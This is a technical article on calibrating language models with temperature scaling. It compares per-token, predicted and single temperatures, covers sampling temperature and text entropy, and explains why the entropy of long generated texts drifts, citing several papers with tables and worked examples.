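A single temperature borrowed from similar questions removed over half of the calibration error, and the predicted temperature removed about a third of what was left. With fewer than about 30 labelled questions from the subject, the predicted temperature worked better than one fitted to those questions. A network trained on the 7-billion-parameter model also improved the calibration of the 70-billion-parameter version. On BIG-bench, a more varied collection of tasks, any difference between the method and a single borrowed temperature was within the margin of error. Predicting a separate temperature for each question was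 slightly worse than using the task average.

In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024), Xie, Chen and colleagues instead predict a temperature for every token. They argue that only a small share of the tokens in most responses carry the answer, so a single T fitted to whole responses mostly reflects the other tokens. Their method adds one transformer layer that takes the model's final features and outputs a temperature at each position. They fitted this layer, and a single T for comparison, on general instructions and responses unrelated to the tests. The table gives ECE. For TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, which use free-text answers, confidence is the average probability of the response's tokens.

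| Model and test | Uncorrected | One T | T per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |

Xie and colleagues fitted a single temperature T to general text, and it did little for the calibration of Llama-2-7B-Chat on MMLU. Shen and colleagues fitted T to exam questions and got a large improvement for the same model. The data used to fit T can therefore matter more than the method.

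Much of the advantage of per-token temperatures came from the loss that Xie and colleagues used to fit them. When the model's top token is right, this loss is ordinary cross-entropy with weight 1 − α. When it is wrong, the target is the uniform distribution, with weight α:

$$L = \begin{cases} -(1-\alpha)\log p_y & \text{if the top token is right} \\[4pt] -\dfrac{\alpha}{K}\displaystyle\sum_{k}\log p_k & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

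Ordinary cross-entropy can fall even as a model becomes more confident in a wrong token. Suppose the correct token is "Paris", but the model gives "Lyon" slightly more probability and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. Lowering the temperature moves probability from those tokens to both cities, which reduces the loss but makes the model more confident in Lyon. With ordinary cross-entropy, the per-token method had an ECE of 0.226 on MMLU, not far below the 0.270 of a single temperature. The new loss lowered the per-token method's ECE to 0.125, but it was not used to fit the single temperature.

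*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) later found that one fitted temperature gave better calibration than per-token temperatures and also separated right answers from wrong ones better. Lamb and colleagues tested instruction-tuned Llama, Ministral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on short questions. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and computed confidence from the groups in seven ways. They attribute the difference to per-token temperatures overfitting filler words. This doesn't contradict the result from Xie and colleagues, who measured confidence from token probabilities rather than over meanings.

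When confidence is measured as the share of sampled answers that agree, temperature must be applied during sampling. Suppose a calibrated model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "Lyon" 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, 94% of its samples name Paris, so the share overstates the model's confidence. At a temperature of 2, 67% do. Lamb and colleagues found that the fixed low temperatures common in earlier work produced this kind of overconfidence.

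### When the provider hides the logits

Some providers return log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens. These are enough for temperature scaling on multiple-choice questions if they include all the answer letters, since log-probabilities can replace logits.

If a provider returns only text, the user can sample each question repeatedly and calculate the share of answers that agree in meaning. With labelled questions, the user can then try several of the provider's temperature settings and keep the one whose shares best match accuracy. This takes many samples. If the true probability of an answer is 0.7, its share is typically off by 0.14 with 10 samples and by 0.06 with 50.

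Asking the model to state its confidence takes less computation but was less reliable in tests by Shen and colleagues. On MMLU, the stated confidence of Llama-2-Chat 7B had an ECE of 0.315, compared with 0.260 for its uncorrected token probabilities. Combining several stated confidences lowered the ECE to 0.202, far above the 0.078 achieved with the predicted temperature. Llama-2-Chat 7B dates from 2023, and stronger models may do better. Like any other probabilities, stated confidences can be recalibrated on labelled questions.

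### Temperature as a sampling setting

The temperature setting in a chatbot or programming interface uses the same formula as temperature scaling, but users choose its value to make text more predictable or more varied, without fitting it to labeled data. A system can use both kinds of temperature. For example, it might write an answer at a temperature of 0, always picking the most likely token, and report a confidence computed at a fitted temperature of 2.

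A higher temperature raises the entropy of a single prediction, but Mattei and Loureiro show that it does not necessarily raise the entropy of whole texts. Applying a temperature to a whole text would mean raising its probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the same quantity over every possible text, which is too large to compute. Software instead applies the temperature to each token in turn, and a change in an early token changes the probabilities of later ones.

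Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After A, it picks one of 1,000 equally likely words. After B, it always writes the same word.

| Temperature | Probability of A | Entropy of the two-token text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 6.5 nats |
| 2, applied to each token | 0.75 | 5.7 nats |
| 2, applied to the whole text | 0.99 | 6.9 nats |

Raising the temperature token by token makes B more likely, and B leads to a single text, so the texts as a whole become less varied even though no individual prediction becomes sharper. The effect is much smaller in Mattei and Loureiro's own example, which has two possible tokens at each of two steps. With their probabilities, raising T from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the entropy from 1.077 to 1.067 nats. They do not establish whether real language models behave this way at ordinary settings.

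The best sampling temperature may also differ between problems. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) tested four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on problems in maths, programming and social reasoning. They sampled 1,024 solutions per problem at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one at 0. The combined samples included a correct solution for 7.3 percentage points more of the problems than the 1,024 samples at a temperature of 0.6 did.

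That comparison gives the combined samples about twelve times as much computation. A fairer check used Qwen3-4B on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME maths competition. Increasing the number of samples at one temperature from 1,024 to 13,312 solved no more problems, but spreading samples over several temperatures solved two more, a gain of 6.7 percentage points.

The evidence that some problems need a particular temperature is weaker. In one example, the model succeeded twice in 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and never at 0.9. If its true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, it would fail every attempt at 0.9 about 14% of the time.

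Average accuracy per attempt hardly changed with temperature, so the method helps only when something, such as a program that checks answers, can pick out the rare correct solution. The model's entropy can't reliably do this. Wu and colleagues found that at higher temperatures, correct solutions had lower average entropy than incorrect ones on easy problems, but not consistently on hard ones.

### Why the entropy of long texts drifts

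A calibration temperature is best when average log loss equals average entropy. The same condition can apply to whole texts. A language model is entropy-calibrated if the entropy per token of the text it writes equals its log loss per token on human text. The text becomes incoherent if the entropy is too high and repetitive if it is too low.

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that the entropy of generated text rose as the text grew longer. It reports both this entropy and the log loss on human text as perplexity.

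| Model | Perplexity on human text | Same measure on its own long texts |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| LSTM, news text | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer, news text | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2, web text | 23.7 | 61.2 |

For GPT-2, the difference is nearly one nat per token. (LSTMs are an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time.)

The drift occurs because log loss measures predictions that follow human text, whereas a model generating text continues from its own earlier tokens. Braverman and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose a model is perfect except that, at each token, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching permanently to random words. This raises its log loss on human text by only about 0.001 nats per token, because the switch never occurs in human text. But after 1,000 tokens, 63% of the texts it generates have switched to random words. If ordinary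 text has an entropy of 3 nats per token and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, the average entropy at that point is about 7.9 nats per token.

The problem shrinks only slowly as models get larger. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured the gap between entropy and log loss in base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Making a model ten times as large reduced the gap by only about 11% on average for Wikipedia passages and stories, but by roughly half for programming solutions.

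They suggest that rare tokens cause the difference. If a model writes a token it saw only once in training, it has little idea how to continue. Suppose the token of rank i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^s. The chance of writing a token seen only once in m training tokens then shrinks like

$$m^{1/s-1}$$

For code, s was about 1.5, so the chance falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of m. For ordinary text, s was close to 1, so the chance hardly falls, because more data keeps adding new rare tokens. The measured trends were fairly close to these predictions, but three datasets are not enough to establish the relationship.

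A sampling temperature below 1 reduces the drift but also reduces diversity. A base model's next-token probabilities are already close to calibrated on human text, so its log loss on that text is lowest near T = 1 and rises at lower temperatures. Suppose one word has a probability of 0.5 and another 0.01. At a temperature of 0.8, the ratio between them grows from 50 to 133, so the model writes the rarer word less often than people do. A single temperature therefore cannot keep both the entropy of long texts and the probabilities of single words at the right level. Cao and colleagues found this trade-off at every temperature they tried between 0.8 and 0.95.

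Instruction tuning had the same two effects, lowering entropy and raising log loss on human text. In the largest tuned models, entropy ended up below the log loss, so a higher temperature would be the right correction for them. The size of the effect varied between model families.

Braverman and colleagues proved that a temperature applied to whole texts can correct the drift without losing diversity, but nobody can compute this adjustment exactly. Their approximation looks one token ahead and avoids words that would leave the model very uncertain about the next one. It lowered the perplexity of an LSTM's generated text by almost 20 points.

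Cao and colleagues extended this idea to the rest of the text. If H(y_t) is the total entropy the model expects after writing token y_t, the adjusted probability is

$$\tilde{p}(y_t) \;\propto\; p(y_t)^{1+a_t}\, e^{-a_t H(y_t)}$$

where training chooses a_t for each position to minimise log loss. Unlike an ordinary temperature, this adjustment can keep a rare word that leads somewhere predictable and suppress a common one that leads to confusion. They proved that it brings entropy close to log loss without raising the log loss, provided that a network can predict H accurately. As it stands, the procedure would need a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, so it is not yet practical.
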